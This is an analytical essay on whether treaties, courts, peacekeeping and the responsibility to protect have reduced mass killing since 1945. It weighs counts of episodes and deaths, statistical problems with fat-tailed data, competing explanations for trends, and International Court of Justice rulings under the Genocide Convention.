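# Have the institutions built after past atrocities reduced mass killing, and would their effect survive advanced AI?

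## What was built after past atrocities, and how one could tell whether it works

Since 1945 states have created treaties, courts, doctrines and peacekeeping missions to prevent or punish mass atrocities. Together these form a prevention regime, although nobody designed it as one. States added each part after a catastrophe, usually one that the existing parts had failed to stop.

| Failure | Response |
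|---|---|
| The Holocaust and other Nazi crimes | 1945–46: the Allied powers try surviving Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. 1948: the UN General Assembly adopts the Genocide Convention |
| Ethnic cleansing in the Yugoslav wars | 1993: the UN Security Council creates a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia |
| The genocide in Rwanda | 1994: the Security Council creates a tribunal for Rwanda |
| Courts that exist for one war only and open after the killing has begun | 1998: states adopt the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of a permanent International Criminal Court (ICC). 2002: the treaty enters into force |
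| Peacekeepers who could not or would not stop massacres in Rwanda and at Srebrenica | From 1999: the Security Council instructs peacekeepers, first in Sierra Leone, to protect civilians |
| Inaction over Rwanda, and a quarrel over NATO's unauthorised war in Kosovo | 2005: UN members endorse the responsibility to protect, under which outsiders may act through the Security Council when a state fails to shield its own population |

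Schabas, in *Convention for the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, traces the word "genocide" to the lawyer Raphael Lemkin, who first used it in a book of late 1944. The Convention was adopted on 9 December 1948 and took effect in January 1951, once twenty states had ratified it. Between the trials that followed the Second World War and the Yugoslav tribunal of 1993, no international court could try a person for genocide. During that period the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia, which had joined the Convention in 1950.

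### What counts as an atrocity

Lawyers and statisticians define atrocities differently, and much of the disagreement about whether atrocities have declined results from people using different definitions.

The 1948 Genocide Convention and the Rome Statute define genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, in whole or in part. The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. Whether an act is genocide depends mostly on the intent behind it. Forcibly transferring children in order to destroy their group is genocide even if nobody is killed. A government can kill a hundred thousand political opponents without committing genocide,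 because political opponents are not among the protected groups.

Under the Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021), crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation, torture, rape, persecution and enforced disappearance that the perpetrator knowingly commits as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. The attack must also carry out or further the policy of a state or an organisation, so a lone murderer's killings do not qualify, however many there are. Unlike genocide, crimes against humanity require neither a protected group nor an intent to destroy one. Genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes are together called atrocity crimes.

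Researchers who count mass killings need a threshold they can apply using news reports, without a trial. The Early Warning Project's *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings through 2023* (2024), from a forecasting group at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, defines a mass killing as the death of at least 1,000 civilians within a year or less through the deliberate actions of an armed group in their own country, because they belonged to a particular group. That can be any kind of group, and deaths from deliberate starvation count. The project excludes killing across borders because, it says, it can forecast killing within countries more reliably. It therefore leaves out Russian forces' attacks on civilians in Ukraine, the Saudi-led coalition's killings in Yemen and the war between Israel and Hamas.

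One-sided violence has a much lower threshold. The *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson 2026), the manual for a dataset from Sweden's Uppsala Conflict Data Program, defines it as the use of armed force against civilians by a government or formally organised group that results in at least 25 deaths in a calendar year, regardless of borders. Starvation under siege does not count, because nobody has used a weapon on the person who starves, and the definition expressly excludes killings of prisoners in government custody. The dataset gives low, best and high estimates for each year. Coders normally use the lower number for the best estimate when they cannot tell which of two conflicting reports is more reliable, so the series tends to undercount deaths.

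The Philippine "war on drugs" shows how much these definitions differ. Rodrigo Duterte began it when he became president in 2016, and police and gunmen killed thousands of people they accused of using or selling drugs. This was not genocide, because drug suspects are not a national, ethnical, racial or religious group. It may have been a crime against humanity. Judges confirmed three such counts against Duterte on 23 April 2026, according to the International Criminal Court's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026). He denied them all when his trial opened on 30 November, the news agency AFP reported in *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial* (2026). The Early Warning Project lists the campaign as a mass killing by the state. The episode was still open at the end of 2023, because an episode closes only after three consecutive years with fewer than 100 deaths. The Uppsala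 data can include only some of the killings. They include an unarmed suspect whom police shot in the street but not a suspect who died in a cell, and if it is uncertain who did the killing, the death is included only in the high estimate.

Even the death toll is disputed. The Philippine government admits to more than 6,000 deaths in police operations. ACLED, a project that logs individual events of political violence, had counted at least 7,742 civilian deaths by 2021 and called that figure conservative. *Violence and Autocratization in the Philippines* (2025) cites the ICC prosecutor's estimate of 12,000 to 30,000.

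Legal labels also arrive late, which makes them hard to use for measuring trends. The UN-backed Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC) convicted two Khmer Rouge leaders of genocide in November 2018, some forty years after the regime fell. The ECCC's *Case 002/02* limits those convictions to the killing of the Vietnamese and Cham minorities; the killing of the far more numerous Khmer victims was treated as other crimes. Ciorciari records that appeal judges upheld the genocide conviction of one of the leaders, Khieu Samphan, only in September 2022. In October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia, captured the city of El Fasher in Darfur and massacred civilians there. UN investigators have found that the killings bear the markers of genocide, according to allAfrica's *'El Obeid Must Not Become the Next Crime Scene' Warn UN Investigators* (2026), but the case is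 still at the stage of investigation. Statistical studies therefore mostly try to explain one-sided violence or mass killing, and use the legal categories to describe what courts do.

### Six ways the regime could work

Institutional learning should mean that less killing happens because of what states built. States could have adopted every text in the table above without achieving this. The parties to the Rome Statute claim such an effect in its preamble, where they resolve to end impunity "and thus to contribute to the prevention of such crimes". The claim that ending impunity helps prevent these crimes is empirical and could be false.

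There are six channels through which it, and the rest of the regime, could turn out to be true:

1. Deterrence. A minister or commander holds back because he fears punishment. He has to believe that arrest is reasonably likely, and he has to care more about that than about whatever the killing would gain him.
2. Expression. Courts brand conduct as wrong, and soldiers, followers or the wider public come to see it that way, whether or not anyone is afraid of prison.
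3. Physical protection. Armed peacekeepers stand between attackers and civilians, patrol a road, or open the gates of their base to people in flight.
4. Pressure on leaders and their backers. Sanctions, mediation, suspended aid or a threat to stop arms deliveries change what a government stands to lose. The target may be the foreign patron rather than the killers.
5. Removal. Arrest or military defeat takes the perpetrators out of action. This works even on people whom no threat could move.
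6. Repair. Trials, truth commissions, reparations and purges of officials, which go by the collective name of transitional justice, make it less likely that violence returns to the same country.

Public argument about international courts tends to consider only the first item on this list, deterrence. The political scientist Dancy (2024), in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*, points out that the founding statutes of the ICC and of the Yugoslav and Rwandan tribunals never mention deterrence, even though the Yugoslav tribunal's first annual report promised "a powerful deterrent". The Rome Statute's stated goal is prevention, and deterrence is one means to it. Sceptics say that men who organise massacres already risk death and are unlikely to be deterred by a distant court. Dancy largely accepts this, but replies that these men, and even more so the people who carry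 out their orders, act within groups whose norms approve of killing, so authoritative condemnation from outside might restrain them where a threat would not.

Through deterrence and expression, a conviction may affect the convicted person and the groups fighting in the same country, armed groups elsewhere in the region, or the world at large. An institution might succeed at one of these levels and fail at another, so a study of only one level will miss its effects at the others.

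### Why the effect is hard to measure

Dancy recounts that in 2002 the Afghan warlord Abdul Rashid Dostum called together ninety of his commanders to explain that the ICC might one day prosecute them for what they did. This is about as direct a sign of deterrence as anyone could find. But nobody can observe how many people those commanders would have killed if there had been no ICC and Dostum had held no meeting, so we cannot directly count how many lives, if any, were saved.

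The usual substitute is to compare places that had a court or a peacekeeping mission with places that did not. This comparison is subject to selection effects, because institutions are not distributed at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peacekeepers deploy to ten wars that would each kill 1,000 civilians without them, and that they save 400 people in each. Ten milder wars get no peacekeepers, and 300 civilians die in each. Wars with peacekeepers then have 600 deaths each and wars without them have 300, so someone comparing the two groups may conclude that peacekeepers double the killing, although they prevented 4,000 deaths.

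Selection can also make an institution look more effective than it is. Dancy counts 71 new armed conflicts between 1998 and 2020 in states that belong to the ICC and 136 in states that do not. A new conflict began in 3.3% of the country-years under the court's jurisdiction (a country-year is one country observed for one year) and in 6.1% of those outside it. The court may have little to do with this large gap. A government that expects to fight a rebellion has good reason not to join a body that could put its generals on trial, so the members may have been more peaceful to begin with. The figures also cover new conflicts rather than atrocities. Dancy says the pattern needs much more scrutiny.

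Comparing a country with its own past removes some of these differences but introduces a new problem. Courts and troops tend to arrive when killing is near its peak, and killing tends to fall from a peak whatever outsiders do, so a before-and-after comparison will count a decline that would have happened anyway as an effect of the institution. Comparisons between countries can also mislead. If a judgment in The Hague frightens or persuades commanders all over the world, it also affects countries without a tribunal, so comparing them with countries that have one will understate the effect.

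Good statistical work can reduce all of these problems, but it can do less about the shortage of cases. The Early Warning Project recorded two new mass killings in 2023, in a world of nearly 200 states. With so few onsets, a few years of good or bad luck can look like a trend.

The cases also vary greatly in size. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) puts deaths from organised violence in 2025 at more than 255,000 across 65 active conflicts, and attributes the high toll mainly to the war in Ukraine, the bombardment of Gaza, and the killing of civilians in Sudan, above all at El Fasher. Estimates for El Fasher alone differ tenfold. *Written Testimony* (Raymond, 2026), submitted to a British parliamentary committee, cites a UN finding of at least 6,000 killed in the first six days. It also gives the assessment of Raymond's own research group that as many as 60,000 may have died over October and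 November, based on satellite images of what appear to be piles of corpses and on reports from the ground. The two figures cover different periods, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but the gap between them is 54 times the threshold for a mass killing.

Because of this inequality, whether an institution appears to work can depend on whether one counts episodes or deaths. Suppose that without the institution there would be ten massacres of 2,000 people each and one of 500,000. If it prevented five of the smaller ones, the number of atrocities would fall from eleven to six. Researchers counting episodes would report a large success, although the number of deaths would fall by less than 2%.

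### Why the answer matters for suffering risk

A suffering risk is the risk of future suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. There are by definition no past cases to count, so one natural way to estimate its likelihood is to start from how often people with power over others have killed or tormented them, and how seldom anybody stopped them. This assumes that the future will resemble the past, and institutional learning is the most obvious reason why it might not. If the prevention regime has lowered the rate of mass killing, an estimate based on the whole twentieth century is too high. If killing fell in some decades for other reasons, such as the end of a particular set of wars, the lower rate will last only as long as those reasons do. The size of the correction also depends on which atrocities the regime prevents. A regime that stops massacres by weak militias but not by powerful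 states would justify only a small change, because the worst outcomes would most likely come from very powerful actors.

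## Counts of mass killing since 1945

If the prevention regime had worked on a large scale, the number of people killed should show some trace of it, but whether it does depends on the measure. The number of mass-killing episodes fell after the early 1990s and has risen since about 2011. Annual deaths show no steady trend because one or two catastrophes dominate them. Deaths per head of world population look most favourable because the population has more than tripled since 1950.

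### Episodes

*Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) provides the longest list that covers both governments and armed groups, with 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017. An episode begins when an organised armed force deliberately kills at least 25 civilians in a year, drawn disproportionately from one political, ethnic or religious group, in order to shrink the group, expel it or change its political behaviour. It ends when deaths drop below 25 a year. The researchers took candidate cases from broader datasets and histories, then examined the evidence of intent in each. Only 28% of the cases in Uppsala's one-sided violence data qualified. The researchers set the threshold low to include campaigns that could have become genocides but did not. Of the 201 episodes, 85 meet their test for genocide or "politicide" (the destruction of a political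 group), which requires at least 1,000 deaths in all and either public statements of intent or signs of organised preparation.

The number of episodes under way peaked in 1992, fell, and began to rise again in 2011. The share that meet the genocide test has fallen steadily since 1989, and episodes have become less deadly over the whole period. Butcher and colleagues infer that attempts are about as common as before but escalate less often. This is the most favorable finding for the prevention regime in any of these counts, because peacekeepers and mediators spend much of their effort trying to stop escalation. Better reporting may account for part of the apparent decline in severity. Reporters now notice small massacres that nobody outside the district would have heard of in 1955, and counting each extra small episode lowers the average severity even if no lives were saved. But better reporting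 cannot explain the whole change, since the absolute number of genocidal episodes has also fallen since 1992.

The Early Warning Project, which uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths, counted 21 mass killings under way at the end of 2023, the most in twenty years. The total was therefore at least that high around 2003, a decade after the supposed turning point. Twelve of the 21 began in 2011 or later. Two began in 1948: the Myanmar army's campaigns against minorities in the east of the country, and North Korea's killing of suspected political opponents.

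Totals for recent years are provisional because coders often recognise the beginning or end of a mass killing years late. When in doubt, they assume that nothing has changed. In their review of 2023, they added killings by Islamist groups in Burkina Faso, which they dated back to 2019, and closed the case of India's Maoist rebels, whose killings had dropped below 100 a year in 2019.

Despite the record total, mass killing by governments of their own people was no more widespread in 2023 than in 2014. Eight governments were carrying out mass killings inside their own countries at the end of 2023. The Early Warning Project's *State of the World* (2015) also listed eight for 2014, and described the share of countries affected, about 5%, as near its lowest since the Second World War. The project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) covers 168 countries, so eight is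 still just under 5%. The 21 episodes outnumber the governments because armed groups account for ten and some governments now have several campaigns running at once (Myanmar has three and Ethiopia two). The project leaves out killing across borders, so these counts do not cover Ukraine or Gaza.

### Deaths, and deaths per head

Recorded deaths from one-sided violence rose from about 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025, according to Uppsala's coders, the most since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Uppsala University's *UCDP*, which summarises the 2025 data, attributes the jump mainly to the massacres at El Fasher. A record 55 governments and groups killed enough civilians that year to enter the data. Governments killed almost 5,900 of the victims, or fewer than one in twelve, according to Rustad.

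The 2025 total depends heavily on the disputed death toll in El Fasher. One-sided deaths rose by some 62,000 in a year. The UN's minimum of 6,000 killed in the opening days of the assault on the city is too low to explain that rise, so the coders almost certainly accepted an estimate in the tens of thousands. With the UN minimum, 2025 might not have been the worst year since 1994. The true figure could also be higher. According to Arab News' *UN* (2026), the UN's human rights chief said in February 2026 that thousands more of Sudan's dead were unidentified or missing.

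Sources also differ, by a smaller margin, on the total for all organised violence, fighters included. The publisher's web page for Rustad's report gives more than 255,000 deaths for 2025, but the report's summary gives about 245,000 and Uppsala University 244,600. The lower total is safer because the components in the summary (153,000 deaths in conflicts involving states, 14,500 in fighting between other groups and 76,500 from one-sided violence) add up to about 244,000. This is a violent period by either figure. Rustad finds that conflicts involving states killed more people in the past five years than in the twenty years before.

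The Uppsala series on one-sided violence starts in 1989. For earlier decades, researchers have to reconstruct death tolls from censuses, interviews and graves, and their results vary widely. Tufts University's *Introducing the case studies* sets out the estimates for Cambodia. One demographic study puts violent deaths between 1970 and 1979 at about 1.4 million. The historian Ben Kiernan attributes 1.67 million deaths of all kinds to the Khmer Rouge; if 31% of these were executions, as another scholar's figure suggests, the regime executed about 520,000 people. A survey of mass graves found the remains of roughly 1.1 million people. The Tufts researchers settle on a range of 650,000 to 1.4 million violent deaths. The gap between those two figures, 750,000 deaths, is about ten times the worldwide toll of one-sided violence in 2025.

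Relative to world population, even 2025 was far less deadly than the worst years of the past half-century. The deaths of 2025 come to a little under 1 per 100,000 people worldwide. In 1994, at least half a million people died in Rwanda alone, or about 9 per 100,000 people worldwide. A million violent deaths over the Khmer Rouge's nearly four years in power would be about 6 per 100,000 a year, before adding anyone killed elsewhere.

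Per-head figures are the right way to judge whether an average person has become safer, and so whether something now restrains killers that did not before. They don't measure how much suffering there is, because if the number of victims stays the same while the population triples, the per-head figure still falls by two thirds.

### The case for a decline

In his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known argument that violence has declined over the long term. Much of the decline he describes appears only in rates per person. He regards the absence of war between great powers since 1945, which historians call the "long peace", as part of that decline.

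In *East Asia's Other Miracle*, Bellamy (2017) calculates that East Asia accounted for around 80% of the world's mass atrocities at the height of the Cold War and less than 5% by 2015. He attributes the decline partly to stronger states whose rulers accepted some responsibility for their populations, governments that put trade and growth first, and habits of cooperation between neighbours.

A region's share of the world total can fall because killing rises elsewhere, as it had in Syria, Iraq and South Sudan by 2015. But killing on the scale of Cambodia's did stop in East Asia and has not returned. According to Gallagher's review of *East Asia's Other Miracle*, Bellamy treats all ten cases of mass violence in Myanmar, with an estimated 158,000 civilian deaths, as over by the election of 2015. However, the Early Warning Project dates a mass killing of the Rohingya minority there to 2016 and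 another, of people suspected of opposing military rule, to 2021. It never considered the killing in the east of the country to have ended. These three episodes, together with those in North Korea and the Philippine drug war, made up five of the 21 under way at the end of 2023, or nearly a quarter. The five are mostly far smaller than the catastrophes of the 1960s and 1970s, so the improvement is much clearer in the number of deaths than in the number of episodes.

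### Why calm decades prove little

The statistical objection to all this is based on how deaths are distributed across events. In a fat-tailed distribution, the largest events account for most of the total. When x is very large, the chance that an event kills more than x people is roughly proportional to x raised to the power −α. If α is 0.5, events ten times as large are only about three times as rare. If α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, which in practice means that the average of past events is a poor guide to the true average.

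Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found tails of this kind in conflicts over the past 2,000 years. No war can kill more people than exist, so the true average number of deaths per war must be finite. To estimate it, they rescaled the death tolls so that the upper limit became infinite, fitted the tail with standard methods, and converted the result back. Their estimate was considerably larger than the average of the recorded wars. They also found no trend in the time between very large conflicts.

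An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that ordinary massacres kill 50,000 people every year, and that catastrophes killing 20 million people each strike independently, at a constant average rate of one per century. The long-run average is then 250,000 deaths a year, four fifths of them from catastrophes. The chance of getting through t years without a catastrophe is e^(−t/100), which is about 50% for 70 years. About half of all 70-year periods would therefore have only 50,000 deaths a year, a fifth of the long-run average, and people living at the end of one could easily mistake this luck for a real improvement.

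Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, recommends waiting three times the average gap between events before concluding that they have become rarer. If events occur independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none for that long is e^(−3), or about 5%, which is the conventional limit for statistical significance. For events that occur once a century on average, the wait would be 300 years.

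But calm decades are equally poor evidence that nothing has improved. Suppose institutions had halved the rate, from one catastrophe every 100 years to one every 200. The chance of 70 quiet years would then be about 70% instead of 50%. Someone who initially thought a halving and no change equally likely should now be 59% confident of the halving. Taleb makes no prediction either way; he objects that Pinker draws a conclusion the data cannot yet support. Cirillo, in *Forecasting* (2020), more bluntly compares the long peace to the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints the target around the holes.

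Other researchers have found similar results for war. In his 2019 book *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no general decline in how deadly wars become once they start. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no decline in the raw sizes of wars between 1816 and 2007, though it also cites work that finds a downward trend. Raw size is a demanding test of decline because the world's population grew more than sixfold over those two centuries, and wars of constant size would have killed a shrinking share of humanity.

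The objection is strong against claims about total deaths but much weaker against claims about the number of episodes. About two new mass killings begin each year, so twenty years should bring around 40, and chance would typically move that number by about six in either direction. A drop to 20 would be hard to attribute to chance, even though one regional upheaval can set off several killings at once. The fall in episodes after 1992 therefore needs an explanation other than chance, while the absence of another killing on the scale of Cambodia's may not.

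### What could explain the fall, and the rise since 2011

Mass killing mostly happens during wars, so a fall in the number of civil wars could help explain any decline in mass killing. Butcher and colleagues used data on 5,741 country-years from 1946 to 2016 to relate the start of targeted killing to several conditions at once. The odds of it starting were about four times as high in a year with a successful coup and about three times as high in a country involved in a war between states. The odds were also higher during civil war. They present these as associations, not causes.

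They also included a marker for the years after 1990, which made almost no difference. With the same wars, coups, income and type of government, a country was about as likely to begin targeted killing after the Cold War as during it. The margin of error is wide, since the figures are compatible with odds 42% lower or 60% higher, and better reporting after 1990 could be hiding a real improvement. For killings that passed the genocide test, the estimated odds were higher after 1990, though that result is also compatible with no change. This counts somewhat against the idea that such killings have become less likely to escalate. If the regime did reduce the number of episodes, it probably did so by helping to prevent or end wars rather than by restraining people already fighting one.

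Changes in the number of wars could explain both the fall in mass killing and its later rise, because the number of conflicts has risen too. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since 1946. But this explanation leaves open why there were fewer wars during the fall.

One possible explanation for the decline is the end of Cold War sponsorship. The United States, the Soviet Union and their allies had armed governments and rebels on several continents, and sometimes protected mass killers after their defeat. China, the United States and most Western countries backed the Khmer Rouge after Vietnam drove it from power in 1979, and it kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations for years. Sponsors withdrew around 1990, which fits a decline that starts in 1992, excluding the wars set off by the collapse of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. The explanation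 also fits the recent deterioration, since rivalry between states has returned. Uppsala University counts two conflicts between states in 2023 and eight in 2025. It fits the years just after 2011 less well, because Syria's government was killing protesters before most of the foreign powers got involved.

Revolutionary governments that set out to remake a whole society, such as Mao's China and the Khmer Rouge, were responsible for some of the largest death tolls after 1945. Their disappearance helps explain the fall in deaths, above all in East Asia, but most of it came too early to explain why the number of episodes began to fall in 1992. Revolutionary aims may also help explain part of the recent rise. Six of the ten episodes that the Early Warning Project attributed to armed groups at the end of 2023 involved Islamist movements, many of which also want to remake society by force. *The East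 Asian Peace*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), cites the political scientist Isak Svensson's argument that East Asia stayed peaceful partly because it had relatively few religious wars. Revolutionary aims do not explain the killing by the militia that took El Fasher, which has no comparable programme.

Wealth and democracy change too slowly to produce a sharp turn in 1992, let alone a fivefold jump in deaths in one year. Mass killing also doesn't fall steadily as they rise. *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly 2006) used data from 1820 to 1998 and found that massacres were most likely at middling incomes and less likely only at very high levels of democracy. Butcher and colleagues find that governments of richer countries are less likely to carry out targeted killing, while killing by armed groups is more common in countries that hold elections without being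 full liberal democracies. The wave of new elections around 1990 moved many countries into that category. Average world income also kept rising after 2011, which should have reduced killing further.

The timing also makes it harder to credit the prevention regime with the decline. When the number of episodes peaked in 1992, the regime consisted of little more than the Genocide Convention, with no international court to try anyone under it. The Yugoslav tribunal, protection mandates for peacekeepers, the ICC and the responsibility to protect all came after the decline had begun. East Asia improved even earlier. According to PRIO, conflicts involving states declined first in Europe, then in East Asia, then in Latin America and finally in Africa, which looks more like a series of regional settlements than the effect of one set of global rules. The later rise began around 2011, when every part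 of the regime was in place.

Defenders of these institutions can reasonably reply that norms can work before courts do. Frank (2018), in *The Reduction of Mass Atrocity Crimes in East Asia*, argues that changing ideas of human rights strengthened the effect of the structural causes of the region's decline in atrocities. Bellamy (2018), in *R2P beyond the West*, also gives weight to rulers' growing acceptance that sovereignty brings responsibilities, alongside changes in the relationship between states and their societies. Defenders can also reply that institutions may have kept a bad decade from being worse. Both replies could be true, but a trend line would not show either. In *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), ACLED judges that governments and armed groups are less restrained in using violence than at any time in recent decades. If so, whatever restraint these institutions once provided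 has weakened, or other forces have overwhelmed it.

On timing alone, the number of wars and the behaviour of outside powers explain the counts better than the institutions built after past atrocities do. Those institutions may have contributed by helping to settle wars or by discouraging outside powers from backing perpetrators, but the counts cannot separate that contribution from everything else that changed after 1990.

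### How the largest atrocities ended

Studying how mass killing ends gives a closer view of outsiders' influence. *How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021) covers all 43 cases since 1945 in which a government or armed group killed at least 50,000 civilians, and classifies how each ended. A case begins in the first year with more than 5,000 deaths and ends in the last such year, provided that deaths stay at or below that number for the next two years.

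| How the killing ended | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 16 | The perpetrators achieved their aim, often by eliminating what they saw as a threat |
| Strategic shift | 16 | They kept power and their goals but stopped relying on mass killing |
| Defeat | 11 | Domestic or foreign forces beat them militarily |

Conley and Hazlett note that other analysts might put nine of the cases in different categories, so the two largest groups may not be exactly equal in size.

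Only four of the 43 cases ended mainly because of foreign armed intervention, and three of those involved a change of regime. No case ended because of a neutral foreign force. Vietnam's overthrow of the Khmer Rouge shows that intervention can end mass killing with little help from international law. Vietnam invaded after Cambodian attacks across its border, and much of the world punished it by continuing to support the government it had removed.

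The World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology* reports that fewer atrocities now end as the perpetrators planned and more end because the perpetrators shift strategy. It concludes that foreigners can encourage such shifts by putting military, political or financial pressure on the perpetrators, by strengthening moderates or by supporting mediation. But atrocities that ended as planned lasted 3.9 years on average and the others 7.3, so many victims had already died before the perpetrators changed course or lost. The foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End*, which summarizes the wider research project, finds that national politics decides how atrocities end, although international policy can affect how the endings unfold.

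Neutral troops ended none of the atrocities on Conley and Hazlett's list, but this partly reflects how the cases were chosen rather than how well peacekeeping works. The list includes an atrocity only after 50,000 civilians have died, so it would leave out a campaign that peacekeepers stopped at 2,000 deaths. Butcher and colleagues use a lower threshold that includes such campaigns, and they name East Timor in 1999 and the Central African Republic in 2011–13 as places where outsiders arguably prevented escalation.

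## Rulings of the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which rules on disputes between states, had never decided a claim of genocide when the number of mass killings peaked in 1992, although the Genocide Convention had been in force for four decades. Several states have since sued under the Convention. In November 2026 the Court for the first time found a state responsible for committing genocide, nine years after the killing. The Court acts much faster on requests for emergency orders, but there is little evidence that these orders have saved many lives.

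### What states promise, and who can sue them

In Article I of the Convention, states undertake to prevent and punish genocide, in peace as well as in war. Later articles oblige them to pass laws with effective penalties and to punish the guilty, including rulers and officials. The Convention also makes conspiracy, attempt, complicity, and direct and public incitement punishable. No article expressly forbids a state to commit genocide itself. In 2007 the Court ruled that the Convention nonetheless prohibits this, reasoning that it would be paradoxical if states had to stop other people from committing genocide but could commit it through their own officials.

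Article IX allows the Convention to be enforced through the Court. If two parties disagree about what the Convention means or whether one of them has complied with it, either can take the dispute to the Court, because both consented to this by joining. The clause covers only genocide, so in a case brought under it the Court cannot hold a state responsible for crimes against humanity, however strong the evidence. The Court can never try individuals.

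More than a dozen states have opted out of Article IX by attaching a reservation when they joined, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. The Court advised in 1951 that a state may attach reservations as long as they are compatible with the Convention's purpose. It applied this in 2006, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Rwanda of genocide in eastern Congo. Rwanda had a reservation to Article IX, and the Court held that it was valid, because it limited only who could sue Rwanda and left Rwanda's duty not to commit genocide untouched. Rwanda was therefore still bound by the Convention, but no state could use Article IX to hold it to account. (It withdrew the reservation two years later.)

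It was also unclear for a long time whether a state could sue if none of its own people had been harmed. The Gambia, a West African country, tested this in 2019 by suing Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar had reservations to other articles but none to Article IX, and in July 2022 the Court let the case go ahead by fifteen votes to one. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, this was the first case brought under the Convention by a state that had not itself been injured. Any party without a reservation to Article IX can now sue any other such party, so victims no longer depend on the few governments with a direct stake.

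### The unused decades

Pakistan brought the first case under the Convention in 1973, to stop India from handing over 195 Pakistani prisoners of war to Bangladesh. Bangladesh wanted to try them for genocide and other crimes committed during its 1971 war of independence. Pakistan dropped the case within the year, and no state brought another until 1993.

In the meantime, the Khmer Rouge carried out mass killings in Cambodia, Guatemala's army massacred Maya villagers in the early 1980s, and Iraq killed tens of thousands of Kurds in 1988. All three countries had joined the Convention without a reservation to Article IX, as had Pakistan, whose army carried out the killings of 1971. No state sued any of the four governments over these killings. Campaigners spent years looking for a government willing to sue Cambodia or Iraq but never found one. A government that sued would have spent money and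 lost goodwill for little gain, and several of the accused had powerful allies. When Rwanda's government organised the genocide of 1994, its reservation would have blocked a case even if another state had been willing to sue.

The Convention also had gaps that would have stopped even a willing state from suing. Indonesia's army and its allies killed about half a million people in 1965–66, but Indonesia had not joined the Convention, and most of the victims were killed as supposed communists, a political group that the Convention does not protect.

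### Bosnia and Croatia

Bosnia sued Yugoslavia (now Serbia) in March 1993, during the Bosnian war. Within three weeks the Court ordered Yugoslavia to do everything in its power to prevent genocide, including genocide by forces it supported. The Court repeated the order in September. In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army, which Yugoslavia financed and supplied, captured Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys.

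In its final judgment, in February 2007, the Court found that the Srebrenica massacre was genocide. It also found that there had been mass killings elsewhere in Bosnia, but was not convinced that the killers there meant to destroy Bosnian Muslims as a group. By thirteen votes to two, it held that Serbia had not committed the genocide. Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb army money and weapons, but to attribute the massacre to Serbia, the judges required proof either that the army was completely dependent on Serbia or that Serbia had directed or controlled the operation in which the killings took place.

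But the judges found, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide, and their explanation of this duty is the part of the judgment that matters most for prevention. A state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but it need not succeed. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the likely killers, which depends on distance, political links and other ties. Serbia had very close ties to the Bosnian Serbs. Its leaders could hardly have been unaware of the danger once Srebrenica was about to fall, and they did nothing. Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbian action would have prevented the genocide.

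To receive compensation, Bosnia had to prove that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had tried to prevent it. Bosnia had not shown this, so the Court awarded none. It also found that Serbia had disobeyed the Court's 1993 orders and had failed in its duty to punish genocide by not handing over Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander.

Croatia sued Serbia in 1999 over the war of 1991–95, and Serbia countersued over Croatia's 1995 offensive, during which around 200,000 Serbs fled. In 2015 the Court rejected both claims. It accepted that forces on each side had committed acts listed in the Convention, such as killing members of the other group, but it did not find that either side had intended to destroy the other group. The Serb forces' conduct was consistent with wanting to drive Croats out of territory that Serb leaders wanted, and expelling a group is different from destroying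 it. Because Article IX covers only genocide, the Court held nobody responsible for the other crimes it accepted had occurred.

The two judgments established the legal test for intent. Perpetrators seldom announce that they mean to destroy a group, so courts usually have to infer intent from their conduct. According to *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026), the Court requires "fully conclusive" evidence. If there is no convincing proof of a general plan, intent to destroy must be the only reasonable inference from the pattern of conduct. The evidence met this test only for Srebrenica in the Bosnian case, and never in the Croatian case. Martin notes that critics say the test makes genocide nearly impossible to prove.

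### Suing during a war

States have recently gone to the Court while the violence was still going on, as Bosnia did. They ask for provisional measures, which are binding orders meant to prevent irreparable harm until the final judgment. The Court can order these without deciding whether genocide is happening, if it finds that it probably has jurisdiction, that the rights the plaintiff wants to protect are plausible, and that there is an urgent risk to them.

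Ukraine sued Russia two days after the February 2022 invasion, arguing that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide as a pretext for war. In March the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, and Russia ignored the order. In 2024 the Court decided that it would rule only on whether Ukraine had committed genocide in eastern Ukraine, as Russia alleged, because the Convention does not govern whether the invasion was lawful.

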